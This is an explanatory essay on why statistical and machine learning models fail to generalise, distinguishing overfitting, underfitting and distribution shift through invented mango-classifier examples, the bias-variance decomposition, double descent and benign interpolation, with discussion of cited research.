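# Why models fail to generalise: overfitting, underfitting, distribution shift and the absence of fitting

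## What it means for a model to fit its data and to generalise

In statistics and machine learning, a model generalises when it predicts well on cases that were not used to build it. Weather forecasts, spam filters and medical risk scores are useful only to the extent that they generalise, because the outcomes of the cases used to build them are already known. A model can predict badly on new cases for several reasons. It may have overfitted, which is the explanation people often give and means roughly that it follows its examples too closely. It may also have missed a pattern in its data, the world may no longer match the data, or the data may never have had any bearing on the prediction. The remedies differ and can conflict. Simplifying a model tends to help if it has overfitted, but makes it worse if it has missed a pattern.

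### Models, parameters and loss

A model here is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of mangoes at the Groningen market. The input is two numbers, colour (from 0 for dark green to 1 for dark brown) and softness (from 0 for rock hard to 1 for mushy), and the outcome is whether the mango is good. Every mango is therefore a point in a square. A model that predicts "good" or "not good" is called a classifier, and it labels part of the square good and the rest not good. One simple family of classifiers divides the square with a straight line and labels everything on one side good.

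Parameters are the adjustable numbers that specify one rule from such a family. For the straight line, they set its tilt and position. For a neural network, they are the weights on its connections, which may number in the billions. Fitting, or training, means setting the parameters using examples with known outcomes. For the mangoes, this could mean buying fifty, recording their colour and softness, eating them to find out which are good, and shifting the line until as few as possible lie on the wrong side.

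The loss measures how wrong a single prediction is. For a classifier, it is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of wrong answers. For a numerical forecast, it is often the squared difference between the forecast and the actual value, so a forecast of 18 degrees on a day that reaches 21 has a loss of 9. "Error" below means average loss, which the examples always give as a percentage of wrong answers.

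### Samples, sources and independent draws

The fifty mangoes are a sample. The buyer cares about the distribution they came from, which is how often each combination of colour, softness and taste turns up at the market. Nobody knows that distribution, so the buyer has to learn about it from the sample.

Without some assumption, you can't infer anything about the fifty-first mango from the fifty you have eaten. *Fundamentals of Learning* (2019), a University of British Columbia lecture for computer science students, gives the example of an adversary who copies the training data and flips every label. A model that was perfect on the originals is wrong on every copy. Learning theory normally rules out such cases by assuming that all examples, old and new, are independent draws from one distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). The lecture illustrates this with a deck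 of cards. If you put each card back and reshuffle before drawing again, the draws are independent. If you don't reshuffle, the next card may depend on where you put the last one back. If you keep the card, the next draw is from a different deck.

Real data rarely meets this standard. The same lecture's running example is someone who records what they eat each day and whether they fall sick. Yesterday's food can cause today's sickness, so the days are not independent, and eating habits change, so the days do not all come from one distribution. The lecturer concludes that the assumption is rarely true but often a good approximation. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, University of Edinburgh course notes by Iain Murray and Arno Onken, more bluntly calls the idea that test cases come from the distribution of interest "a big assumption, that's usually wrong". These views are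 compatible, because an approximation can be useful without being exactly true. But *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that if the old and new distributions may differ, nothing follows about performance on new cases without a further assumption about how the two are related.

### Training, held-out and deployment error

New cases may or may not come from the same source as the training data, so we need three averages. Here f is the model, P is the source of the training data, and Q is the source of the cases on which people use the model.

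- **Training error** is the average loss on the n examples that went into fitting the model: (1/n) × the sum of loss(f(x), y) over those examples.
- **Held-out error** is the average loss on fresh examples from the same source: the expected value of loss(f(x), y) when (x, y) comes from P.
- **Deployment error** is the average loss on the cases of actual use, whatever their source: the expected value of loss(f(x), y) when (x, y) comes from Q.

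The tutorial *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) distinguishes P from Q in the same way, and defines deployment risk as performance under the distribution that matters when someone acts on the decision.

Training error is a poor substitute for the other two because the fitting procedure chose the parameters to make it low. The British Columbia lecture illustrates this with a multiple-choice test of ten questions, each with four options. Random answers score 25% on average, but the best of 1,000 randomly completed answer sheets has an expected score of about 73%. On new questions, random choice still scores 25% on average. A fitting procedure that searches through many parameter settings benefits from the same kind of luck.

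Held-out examples avoid this problem as long as nobody uses them to choose the model. The model is then fixed before it is tested, so measuring its error amounts to estimating an average from a sample. The estimate is still noisy. For a classifier whose true error is 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 test examples and 0.4 with 10,000, so small differences between measured errors may be due to chance.

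Memorising can work better than learning patterns when a test repeats questions already seen. Dive into Deep Learning compares two students preparing for an exam, one who memorises the answers to old papers and one who has a weak memory but picks up patterns and gets 90% of any paper right. The memoriser scores 100% if the exam recycles old questions, but the pattern-finder should do better on fresh ones.

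*Discussion on generalization and margins* (Hsu, 2020) notes that "generalization error" has at least two meanings: the error on fresh data, and the difference between that and training error. The difference is better called the generalisation gap. Confusing the two leads to bad choices. The University of Edinburgh notes describe people who reject the model with the lowest held-out error because its gap is larger than a rival's, and call this misguided, since the goal is low error on new cases. The University of British Columbia lecture quotes with approval a hackathon team that did this because a large gap might be a sign of a lucky held-out score. But a lucky held-out score makes the gap look smaller, so I think most statisticians would agree with the Edinburgh notes.

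### An identity with three terms

The three errors are linked by simple arithmetic:

> deployment error = training error + (held-out error − training error) + (deployment error − held-out error)

Everything on the right of this equation cancels except deployment error, so it holds for any three numbers and requires no assumptions about the model or the world. It is useful because different problems show up in different terms.

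Underfitting, in which a model misses a learnable pattern, shows up as high training error. Overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its sample, widens the generalisation gap because the model does well on its training examples but worse on fresh ones from the same source. The remaining term, the rise from held-out to deployment error, appears when the held-out and deployment data come from different sources. The relation between input and outcome may have changed, which is one form of distribution shift, or the new inputs may be of a kind for which the training data did not determine the output. The model's answers to such inputs are called "unfitted" here, though the term is not an established one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists distribution shift among the questions that do not reduce to the classical three of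 approximation, optimisation and generalisation.

Training error also includes some error that no predictor can avoid. Two mangoes can have the same colour and softness while one is good and the other is not, and no rule that looks only at colour and softness can get both right. The error that remains for the best possible predictor is called the irreducible error. For predicting a fair coin toss, it is 50%. Western Washington University's *ML Evaluation and Experimentation* stresses that this error is irreducible only relative to the inputs. If the rule could also use smell, its error on the mangoes might be lower.

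Irreducible error can seldom be computed, but human performance sometimes gives an upper bound on it. The practical guide *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) gives the example of diagnosis from x-rays, where an untrained person errs 15% of the time, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5% and a team of doctors 2%. The best possible predictor must do at least as well as the team, so irreducible error is 2% or less, and a model with 10% error has at least 8 percentage points of avoidable error.

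A flexible enough model can reach zero training error by memorising even outcomes that its inputs do not determine. The irreducible error then becomes part of the generalisation gap, as Sterkenburg and colleagues show in a short proof. If the best possible predictor errs at rate q on new cases, a model with zero training error must err at least that often on them, so its gap is at least q however much data it was trained on.

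Training and held-out error can be measured before a model is deployed, but the rise from held-out to deployment error cannot, and it can be nearly impossible to predict. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a world that alternates between calm and crisis. In this setting, the drop in performance from training to deployment is the increase in the share of crises multiplied by how much worse the model does in a crisis than in calm. When calculated afterwards with the actual share of crises, this product tracked the observed drops well (a rank correlation of 0.73). The correlation was only 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero, when the share was estimated from the training period instead.

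*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and shifted versions of its test images. It reports three drops in accuracy: from training images to ordinary test images (the generalisation gap), from ordinary to shifted test images, and from training images to shifted ones, which is the sum of the first two.

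### Four classifiers with the same deployment error

The four mango classifiers in this table and their figures are invented. All four learned from fruit sold at the same market stall, with colour and softness as inputs. A and B are still used at that stall. C is too, but the stall now sells a different variety that ripens while still green, so a colour that used to mean "not good" now often means "good". D is now used in a harbour warehouse, where much of the fruit is greener and harder than any the stall ever sold.

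| Invented classifier | Training error | Held-out error | Deployment error | Held-out minus training | Deployment minus held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows accidents of its sample | 1% | 20% | 20% | 19 points | 0 points |
| B: misses a pattern in its sample | 19% | 20% | 20% | 1 point | 0 points |
| C: relation of look to taste has changed | 3% | 4% | 20% | 1 point | 16 points |
| D: new fruit of a kind absent from training | 3% | 4% | 20% | 1 point | 16 points |

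The deployment column shows that all four classifiers fail to generalise, but not what to do about any of them. Other common usages give different counts. Sterkenburg and colleagues, following learning theory, take good generalisation to mean a small generalisation gap, and by that standard only A fails. Google's *Overfitting*, a page of its machine learning course, calls any model overfitted if it does well on training data and poorly on new data. By that definition A, C and D are all overfitted, although nothing is wrong with how C and D learned from the stall's fruit.

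The identity shows how A and B differ. Of A's 20 points of held-out error, 19 come from the gap between its own examples and fresh fruit from the same stall, so more examples from that stall, or a less flexible rule, would probably help. B already gets 19% wrong on the mangoes it learned from. At least 16 of its 20 points of held-out error were avoidable, because C and D use the same two inputs and err on only 4% of fresh fruit from the same stall. Without that comparison, B's error might have been irreducible and B the best possible classifier.

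C and D have identical rows, so they cannot be told apart from the three averages. Calling the new cases "out-of-distribution" does not help either. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn by trial and reward, where the label leaves open whether the change is in the starting conditions, the observations, the way the environment responds or the rewards. Somebody has to examine the new mangoes and check whether the stall used to sell fruit of that colour and softness, and whether fruit that looks the same now tastes different. C's old examples are now misleading and need replacing, whereas D's are still correct about the stall and only need harbour fruit added to them.

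Without the middle column, A (1% training error and 20% deployment error) and C (3% and 20%) would look like the same failure. Ng therefore recommends setting aside some data from the training source, which he calls the "training dev set", as well as test data from where the model will actually be used.

In practice, models often fail for more than one reason. Ng's made-up cat detector has an error of 10% on its training photographs, 11% on new photographs from the same source and 20% on users' photographs, in a task where people make almost no errors. It therefore both misses a pattern and suffers from a mismatch between the training photographs and the users' photographs. The sources of error can also offset one another, because deployment cases are sometimes easier than training cases. A classifier with errors of 1% on training data, 15% on new data from the same source and 5% in deployment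 has a generalisation gap of 14 points, but its users will see little sign of the gap until they encounter harder cases.

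## Overfitting: learning the accidents of a sample

Classifier A in the mango example gets 1% of its own fruit wrong and 20% of fresh fruit from the same stall. Almost any statistician would say that it has overfitted. But researchers define the word in different ways, and in less clear cases the definitions give different verdicts. Formánek (2025), in *Generalization (or Overfitting)*, collects six descriptions of overfitting from statistics and machine learning and condenses them into three definitions:

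1. The model does not generalise.
2. The model is too complex and does not generalise.
3. The model's training error is lower than expected.

### Overfitting as a word for any failure

If overfitting just means not generalising, it can't explain why a model failed to generalise. Google's machine learning course comes close to this usage by calling generalisation the opposite of overfitting. It lists two broad causes of overfitting, a model that is too complex and a training set that doesn't adequately represent real-life data. The second cause is very broad. In one of the course's exercises, a streaming service wants to predict the popularity of new shows over the next three years from hundreds of millions of examples spanning the past ten. According to the course, the model is likely to do badly because viewers' tastes change. With that much data, a model could learn the past ten years almost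 without error, pick up hardly any accidents of the sample, and still count as overfitted by this definition.

There is a reasonable case for the broad usage. People who use a model often know only that it did well in development and badly afterwards, and Google's comparison with an invention that works in the lab but is worthless outside it describes their situation well. There is also no sharp line between an accident of the sample and an unrepresentative sample. If you buy your fifty mangoes on a day when the brown ones are unusually good, the sample misrepresents the stall, and a model that learns to trust brown fruit has learned an accident. The choice of stall can also be seen as an accident, since a rule that holds only there is a peculiarity of the data in much the same sense. More varied data would help in both cases.

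More fruit from the same stall fixes the first problem but not the second. Another of Google's exercises shows what the broad usage of "overfitting" can hide. A model that recommends when to buy a train ticket has low loss on both held-out sets, validation and test, but sometimes makes terrible predictions in real use. Calling this overfitting suggests using a simpler model or more of the same data, but the low test loss is evidence that neither is needed. Prices in the exercise rise as seats fill, so perhaps riders who follow the recommendations are changing the prices. *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, similarly argues that when a model is carried from one population to another, differences between the populations may be a bigger concern than overfitting.

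"Overfitting" therefore has a narrower meaning below. A model overfits when fitting accidents of its training sample raises its error on new data from the same source.

### Copying the nearest example

The one-nearest-neighbour rule is a good test of the definitions because it only memorises. Fleuret's *Over and under fitting* describes the rule as finding the training example closest to the new case and copying its label. A mango buyer who follows it remembers every mango and judges a new one by the old one that looks most like it. The rule's training error is zero if no two mangoes look exactly alike, because each training mango is its own closest example.

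Suppose that colour and softness fully determine whether a mango is good, but an assistant mislabels one mango in ten at random. The same assistant labels the new mangoes used for testing. A perfect judge would disagree with 10% of the assistant's labels, so the irreducible error is 10%.

As the training sample grows, the closest old mango becomes almost identical to the new one, and the two nearly always taste the same. The copied label then disagrees with the new label only if the assistant got exactly one of the two wrong:

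> (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18

If both labels are wrong, they agree again. So the error tends to 18%, which is 8 percentage points worse than the best possible. Collecting more data from the careless assistant won't close that gap. This is overfitting in the narrow sense, because the rule repeats the assistant's accidental errors on new mangoes. Cover and Hart proved that, under some smoothness conditions, the rule's error tends to at most twice the irreducible error, or 20% here. The statistician Cosma Shalizi recalls this result in *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024).

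With an assistant who never makes a mistake, the same rule still has zero training error, and its error on new mangoes now tends to zero too. A model can therefore fit its training data perfectly without overfitting.

Formánek's third definition could survive this test. If the "expected" training error is what a perfect judge would have on the same examples, it is 10% with the careless assistant and zero with the careful one, and the definition is right in both cases. But suppose a slightly different rule takes a majority vote among the 101 closest training mangoes, unless the new mango has exactly the same colour and softness as a training mango, in which case it copies that mango's label. Even with the careless assistant, its training error is zero, because every training mango matches itself. With fine enough measurements, though, no fresh mango matches exactly, so the vote decides every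 new case. The chance that the assistant mislabelled 51 or more of 101 mangoes is negligible, and the error on fresh mangoes tends to 10%, the best possible. The rule therefore predicts as well as any other, even though it has memorised all of the assistant's mistakes and its training error is far lower than expected.

| Rule | Wrong labels | Training error | Held-out error with plenty of data | Irreducible error |
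|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the closest | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copy the closest | 10% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Vote of 101, but copy exact matches | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Only the middle row shows overfitting. The generalisation gap doesn't reliably identify it either, because the last row's 10-point gap is entirely irreducible error.

The definition that mentions complexity has a different problem, because nobody has settled what complexity is. Copying the closest example is simpler to describe than taking a vote of 101, but it divides the square of mangoes much more raggedly. *What is overfitting?*, an abstract on these competing concepts, remarks that the measure of simplicity usually depends on who is judging. Counting parameters doesn't help. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have only one adjustable number, α, but can reproduce any labelling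 of any number of suitably placed points.

Complexity still belongs in the definition because a more flexible family contains more rules, and so more chances that one of them will fit the sample by luck. In the same way, the best of 1,000 randomly completed answer sheets scores well by luck.

### The bias-variance decomposition

The textbook explanation of why flexibility can hurt is the bias-variance decomposition, which applies to numerical predictions with squared loss. Suppose you want to predict a mango's sugar content from its appearance x. Let μ(x) be the average sugar content of all mangoes that look like x, and let σ² be the variance of individual mangoes around that average. Now imagine many buyers who each collect their own sample and fit their own model f. Averaged over the buyers and over new mangoes that look like x, the squared error is

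> σ² + (average of f(x) − μ(x))² + variance of f(x)

The first term is the irreducible error. The second is the squared bias, which measures how far the buyers' average prediction is from the right answer. The third is the variance, which measures how much their predictions differ because they collected different samples. Shalizi derives the formula by expanding the square. The cross terms vanish because a new mango's deviation from its average is zero on average and is independent of the training samples.

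With nearest neighbours, reducing one of the two terms can increase the other. Suppose each buyer predicts the average sugar content of the k closest training mangoes. The variance is about σ²/k, so with k = 1 the total error is at least 2σ², and with k = 100 the variance adds only 1% to the irreducible error. But the hundredth-closest mango may look quite different from the new one, so a larger k tends to increase the bias. As k gets smaller and the model becomes more flexible, the total error typically falls at first because the bias shrinks, then rises when the increase in variance outweighs the reduction in bias. The resulting U-shaped curve is the usual textbook picture of the bias-variance trade-off.

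Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, accepts the formula but objects to the name "trade-off". In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025), he points out that nothing in the algebra makes one term rise when the other falls, and that both can be zero. In the neighbour example, a buyer with 100 times as many mangoes can average over ten times as many neighbours and still draw them from a region a tenth of the size, so both bias and variance fall. Even with the same sample, a different method can reduce one term without increasing the other. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, also calls "trade-off" a misnomer and gives the example of ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. If each model has the same bias, the average has that bias too, and usually less variance.

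Recht also calls the advice that people draw from the trade-off harmful, including the rule that a model needs fewer parameters than data points. In another post, Recht rejects the warning that a model that interpolates its training data (fits every example exactly) won't generalise. In the same post, Recht recommends collecting as much data as possible, splitting it into training and test sets, finding as many models as possible that interpolate the training set, and keeping the one with the lowest test error. Because the model is chosen for its low test error, that error will be somewhat lower than its error on new data. Recht also admits that "there's still a lot of magic" in finding the models.

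On the forum Tildes, some readers of Recht's posts thought he took the trade-off too literally. They saw it as a teaching device for beginners, who tend to assume that a closer fit is always better. The trade-off is a useful rule of thumb for choosing k on a fixed sample, but it is much less useful for neural networks. Geman and colleagues claimed in 1992 that it applies to them, but in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), Neal, Mittal and colleagues found that test error kept falling as they made networks wider, with no sign of the U-shaped curve. In his thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), Brady Neal argues that textbooks and introductory courses should acknowledge that the trade-off does not always hold.

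### Double descent

Sometimes the error follows the U, then falls again. *Deep Double Descent*, by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, illustrates this with noisy points sampled from a cubic curve. A straight line misses most of them, and a cubic polynomial does very well. Raising the degree further makes the predictions worse, until the polynomial has just enough coefficients to pass through every point and swings wildly in between. But a polynomial of degree 1,000 passes through every point and still follows the cubic closely when it is fitted by gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps to reduce the training error.

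Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019, though Wilson traces it back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit all its training data.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of different widths on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 15% label noise. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the width where the networks could just fit the training set, then fell again. Without added label noise, the peak was much smaller and easy to miss. The test error of a single large network also went down, up and down again as training went on, so a rise in the middle of training doesn't prove that more training will make the error worse.

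More training data can also make a model worse. Nakkiran and colleagues found this for models of intermediate size on a translation task with no added noise, when they used 4.5 times as many training examples. A larger training set generally lowers the whole error curve, but it takes a larger model to fit it, so the peak moves to the right and can reach models that were previously past it.

They argue that the peak occurs because, at the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels ruins its predictions everywhere. A larger model can fit the same labels in many ways, some of which predict well. Zhao attributes the peak mostly to variance, which can grow very large near the threshold and shrink again beyond it. Double descent is therefore compatible with the bias-variance formula and contradicts only the assumption that variance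 must keep growing with model size.

Linear regression allows an exact calculation. When there are more coefficients than examples, infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly, so the method needs a further rule to choose among them. The usual choice, which *Double Descent Demystified* sets out, is the setting with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states a theorem by Hastie and colleagues for this rule when the inputs are independent and normally distributed. Let γ be the number of coefficients divided by the number of examples, and S the sum of the squares of the true coefficients. For large problems with γ above 1, the error in excess of the irreducible error approaches

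> S × (1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. With S = 4 and σ² = 1, the excess error is about 10.4 at γ = 1.1, just past the threshold. It drops to 3 at γ = 2, then climbs to 3.7 at γ = 10 and approaches 4 as γ grows, which is the excess error from ignoring the data and always predicting zero. This model reproduces the peak and the second descent, but its very largest versions learn almost nothing from the data. Something else must explain why very large neural networks predict so well, and Zhao warns against taking double descent to mean that larger models always generalise better.

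Researchers also dispute how much of the pattern depends on the way they measure size. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Curth and colleagues found that for several of the methods in the original study, the curve becomes an ordinary U if size is measured by the effective number of parameters. That analysis does not address deep learning. For deep networks, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that there is still no complete theory of double descent, although researchers have characterised it rigorously in simpler models.

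There are several partial explanations. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reviews theoretical work on linear models in which the second descent during training results from label noise combined with differences in how quickly a model learns each feature. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) attribute it to broken ergodicity, a concept from statistical physics that describes the tendency of some physical systems to stay within a small subset of their possible states.

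### How a perfect fit to noise can be harmless

Many papers call a harmless perfect fit to noisy data "benign overfitting". The vote of 101 neighbours is a simple example. Formánek warns that the term contradicts the older senses of "overfitting", in which it was always bad. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation", which avoids the contradiction.

A classical formula seems to rule it out. Shalizi shows that if you keep the training inputs and draw new outcomes for them, the average squared error exceeds the training error by

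> (2/n) × the sum of the covariances between each example's noise and the model's prediction for it

This measures how closely the predictions follow the noise. For any model that interpolates, the formula gives 2σ², twice the irreducible error. But the formula applies to new outcomes at the old inputs, and as Shalizi notes, some interpolators do much better than others at new inputs. The vote of 101, for example, errs 18% of the time on fresh labels for mangoes that exactly match its training mangoes, and 10% of the time on all other mangoes.

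Bartlett and colleagues found something similar in linear regression. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the fitted function as the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which makes the function pass through the noisy examples but has little effect elsewhere.

Neural networks are flexible enough to have such spikes. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomly relabelled the training images in a standard dataset. The networks fitted the random labels nearly perfectly, although there was nothing to learn and the test error was necessarily high. With the original labels, the same networks had low training and test error. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual regularisers, which discourage complicated fits, and the networks did only slightly worse on test images. So neither a limited ability to fit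 noise nor explicit regularisation accounts for the networks' success.

### Simplicity and the gap in the explanation

Wilson argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks or especially mysterious. A learning method can allow for very complicated rules while preferring simple ones that fit the data equally well, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. It uses the higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data, so it can describe simple data sensibly and also fit pure noise exactly. On three test problems, a polynomial of degree 15 with such a penalty did at least as well as both an unpenalised one and a quadratic for every size of training set. Wilson also reproduced the effect of partly wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, which isn't a neural network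 and favours smooth functions. The Gaussian process fitted every label, and its test performance declined gradually as the share of altered labels grew.

Wilson suggests that larger neural networks are more strongly biased towards simple rules, because the settings that amount to simple rules make up a larger share of all the settings that fit the training data. Wilson also cites evidence that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, isn't necessary for finding good settings, although Nakkiran and colleagues had credited it with finding them. Chiang and colleagues drew settings at random until one fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

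Wilson's formal argument relies on a theorem. Before seeing any data, give each possible rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

> error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of examples. Suppose the weight halves with each additional bit that it takes to write the rule down. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a rule that takes 1,000 bits has an error on new cases at most 8 percentage points above its training error. For a rule that takes 100,000 bits, the allowance is 83 points, which is useless. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if it compresses well. Wilson cites a related bound by Lotfi and colleagues, which guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions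 of parameters.

The formula gives a much weaker guarantee for a rule that fits noisy labels perfectly. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a rule that reproduces all of them needs about 0.47 bits per example just to record the mistakes. The formula can then guarantee only an error of at most about 40%, however large the sample, while the vote of 101 neighbours has an error of 10%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues (August 2026) have a more basic objection. Classical learning theory proves that if a class of rules has limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels, then training error is probably close to held-out error for every rule in the class. This holds whatever the distribution of the data, so the advice to use a simple class doesn't depend on the world being simple. The newer explanations start from an enormous class and rely on the simplicity of the rule that the method picks. Sterkenburg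 and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual rules. They accept that bounds like Wilson's are valid, but point out that these are tight only if the rules that fit the data also have large weights, which is an assumption about the data. A rule's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, since a different encoding can make a short description long.

The degree-1,000 polynomial is a small example of this. A reader of Nakkiran and colleagues' post noticed that they had built it from components that are larger for lower degrees, so keeping the coefficients small favours low degrees. When the reader rescaled the components to equal size, keeping the data, the degree and the preference for small coefficients the same, the smallest-norm polynomial overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed that the choice of scaling matters. They added that with the new scaling,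 a very high-degree polynomial is still fairly smooth apart from local spikes and has a much lower test error than one of degree 20.

Wilson makes a good case that benign interpolation and double descent are not special to neural networks. But a preference for simple rules helps only if the right rules are simple in the language the method uses, and Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that calling the preference "simplicity" doesn't show that they are. Wilson answers that real-world data, like neural networks, tend towards short descriptions. That is an empirical claim, and it needs checking in each domain because no learning method can suit every conceivable problem. Batterman and Woodward, whom Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, attribute the success of deep networks on photographs to statistical regularities in real images. Teney and colleagues found that a standard kind of network has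 a preference for simplicity that is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

Greater capacity can make image generators generalise worse. Diffusion models, the leading method for generating images, learn to remove noise added to their training images. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) points to numerical experiments in which increasing the models' capacity led them to memorise their training data and generalise poorly. This happened even though removing noise is a regression problem, for which one might expect a perfect fit to be benign.

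## Underfitting: missing a pattern that was in the data

A model underfits when it misses a learnable pattern in its training data. Classifier B in the mango example underfits. It gets 19% of its training fruit wrong, although C and D show that a much lower error is possible.

### Approximation error, optimisation error and regularisation

A model may miss a pattern because no rule in its family can express it. Suppose mangoes are good exactly when their softness is between 0.3 and 0.7, and softness varies evenly from 0 to 1 among mangoes of every colour. The inputs determine the outcome, so the irreducible error is zero. But the good mangoes lie in a band with bad ones on both sides, and a straight line can only divide the square in two. The best line classes every mango with softness above 0.3 as good, which gets the overripe 30% wrong. Training on a million mangoes wouldn't reduce this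 error, but a rule with two cut-offs would make no mistakes.

Those 30 points are approximation error, which is the error of the best rule in the family minus the irreducible error. Sterkenburg and colleagues don't subtract the irreducible error, so by their definition even a family that contains the best possible predictor has some approximation error if the outcomes are noisy. They also point out that theorems limit how far a trained classifier is likely to fall short of the best one in a simple family, but whoever chooses the family has to judge informally whether its best classifier is any good, because that depends on the subject.

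Training can also fail to find a good rule that the family contains. Optimisation error is the training error that the procedure reached minus the lowest that any rule in the family could reach. It can arise because training stopped too early or because the procedure makes slow progress with that kind of model. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) compares two image classifiers. One is a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over an image. The other is its fully connected counterpart, which has a separate weight for every connection and can represent every function that the first one can, so its approximation error can't be larger. But the fully connected network's error fell much more slowly when both trained on a stream of fresh images.

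The line between these two sources is blurry in practice. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, a training procedure may reach only part of the family, and a rule that no training run will find is effectively missing from the family.

Regularisation can also cause underfitting, because it sacrifices some fit to the training data for simplicity. A common form is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero at every step. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained language models with the standard weight decay of 0.1 and with a strong one of 1.0. When the models saw each text only once, there was little overfitting to prevent, so the strong setting gave a higher loss on held-out text at every compute budget.

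### When there is no more pattern to find

A model can have disappointing accuracy without underfitting. Suppose a buyer needs an error of 5%, and the classifier gets 12% of mangoes wrong, both in the training data and among new fruit. If the irreducible error is also 12%, the classifier has captured everything that colour and softness reveal. If the buyer adds flexibility until the training error reaches 5%, the extra accuracy will come from memorising, and a good model may well become an overfitted one.

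A different rule that uses the same inputs and has a lower error on new cases is better evidence of underfitting. Failing to find such a rule is much weaker evidence against underfitting, because a better rule may exist that nobody has tried.

Language models show how easily people could misjudge this. They predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Some of this loss is irreducible because writers could often have chosen another word, but nobody knows how much. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of held-out code from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year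 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

The models were still well above the irreducible minimum in 2025, even though their loss had been declining slowly, because all of the loss that has disappeared since then was reducible. Some of the later fall may have a cause other than reduced underfitting, since newer training data may resemble OpenAI's code more closely.

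### A rare group behind a low average

People often mistake underfitting for a failure to generalise because they don't check the training error. They see bad predictions on new cases and assume the model fails because the cases are new, although it would do just as badly on its training data. Checking the average training error usually reveals underfitting, but not if the model fits most of its data well and a small part badly.

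Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 training mangoes belong to a common variety that turns brown as it ripens, and 200 to a rare one that stays green. A classifier that has learned to trust brown fruit gets 2% of the common variety wrong (196 mangoes) and 40% of the rare one (80 mangoes). Its training error is 276 out of 10,000, or 2.8%, and its held-out error is about the same. The buyer then takes it to a market where the green variety makes up 80% of the fruit:

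> (0.2 × 2%) + (0.8 × 40%) = 32.4%

The move to the new market exposed underfitting that was already there. The training data included green mangoes with correct labels, and the classifier was getting 40% of them wrong before the move. If soft green mangoes are mostly good and hard ones mostly bad, the pattern was also learnable from the inputs. Judged only by the three averages, this looks like classifier C or D, because error rises by almost 30 points between the held-out and deployment figures.

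Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to correct such errors, because even perfect predictions for the green variety would lower the average training error by only 0.8 percentage points. If the family of rules is too simple to fit both varieties, a change that fixes all 80 mistakes on green fruit might raise the error on the common variety. An increase of just one percentage point there would add 98 mistakes, so a procedure that minimises average error would not make the change.

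*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) describes an extreme case of a model with too little capacity. Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress 10,000 features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Each feature was absent from 99.9% of the examples. Given plenty of data, the network represented five features and largely ignored the other 9,995. All the features were equally common and equally important, so the network ignored most of them because it lacked capacity, not because they were rarer than the rest. Frequency also matters. In a comment published with the paper, the researcher Adam Jermyn reports that such networks started to learn general features once each feature appeared about ten times in the dataset. How far any of this carries over to full-sized models is an open question.

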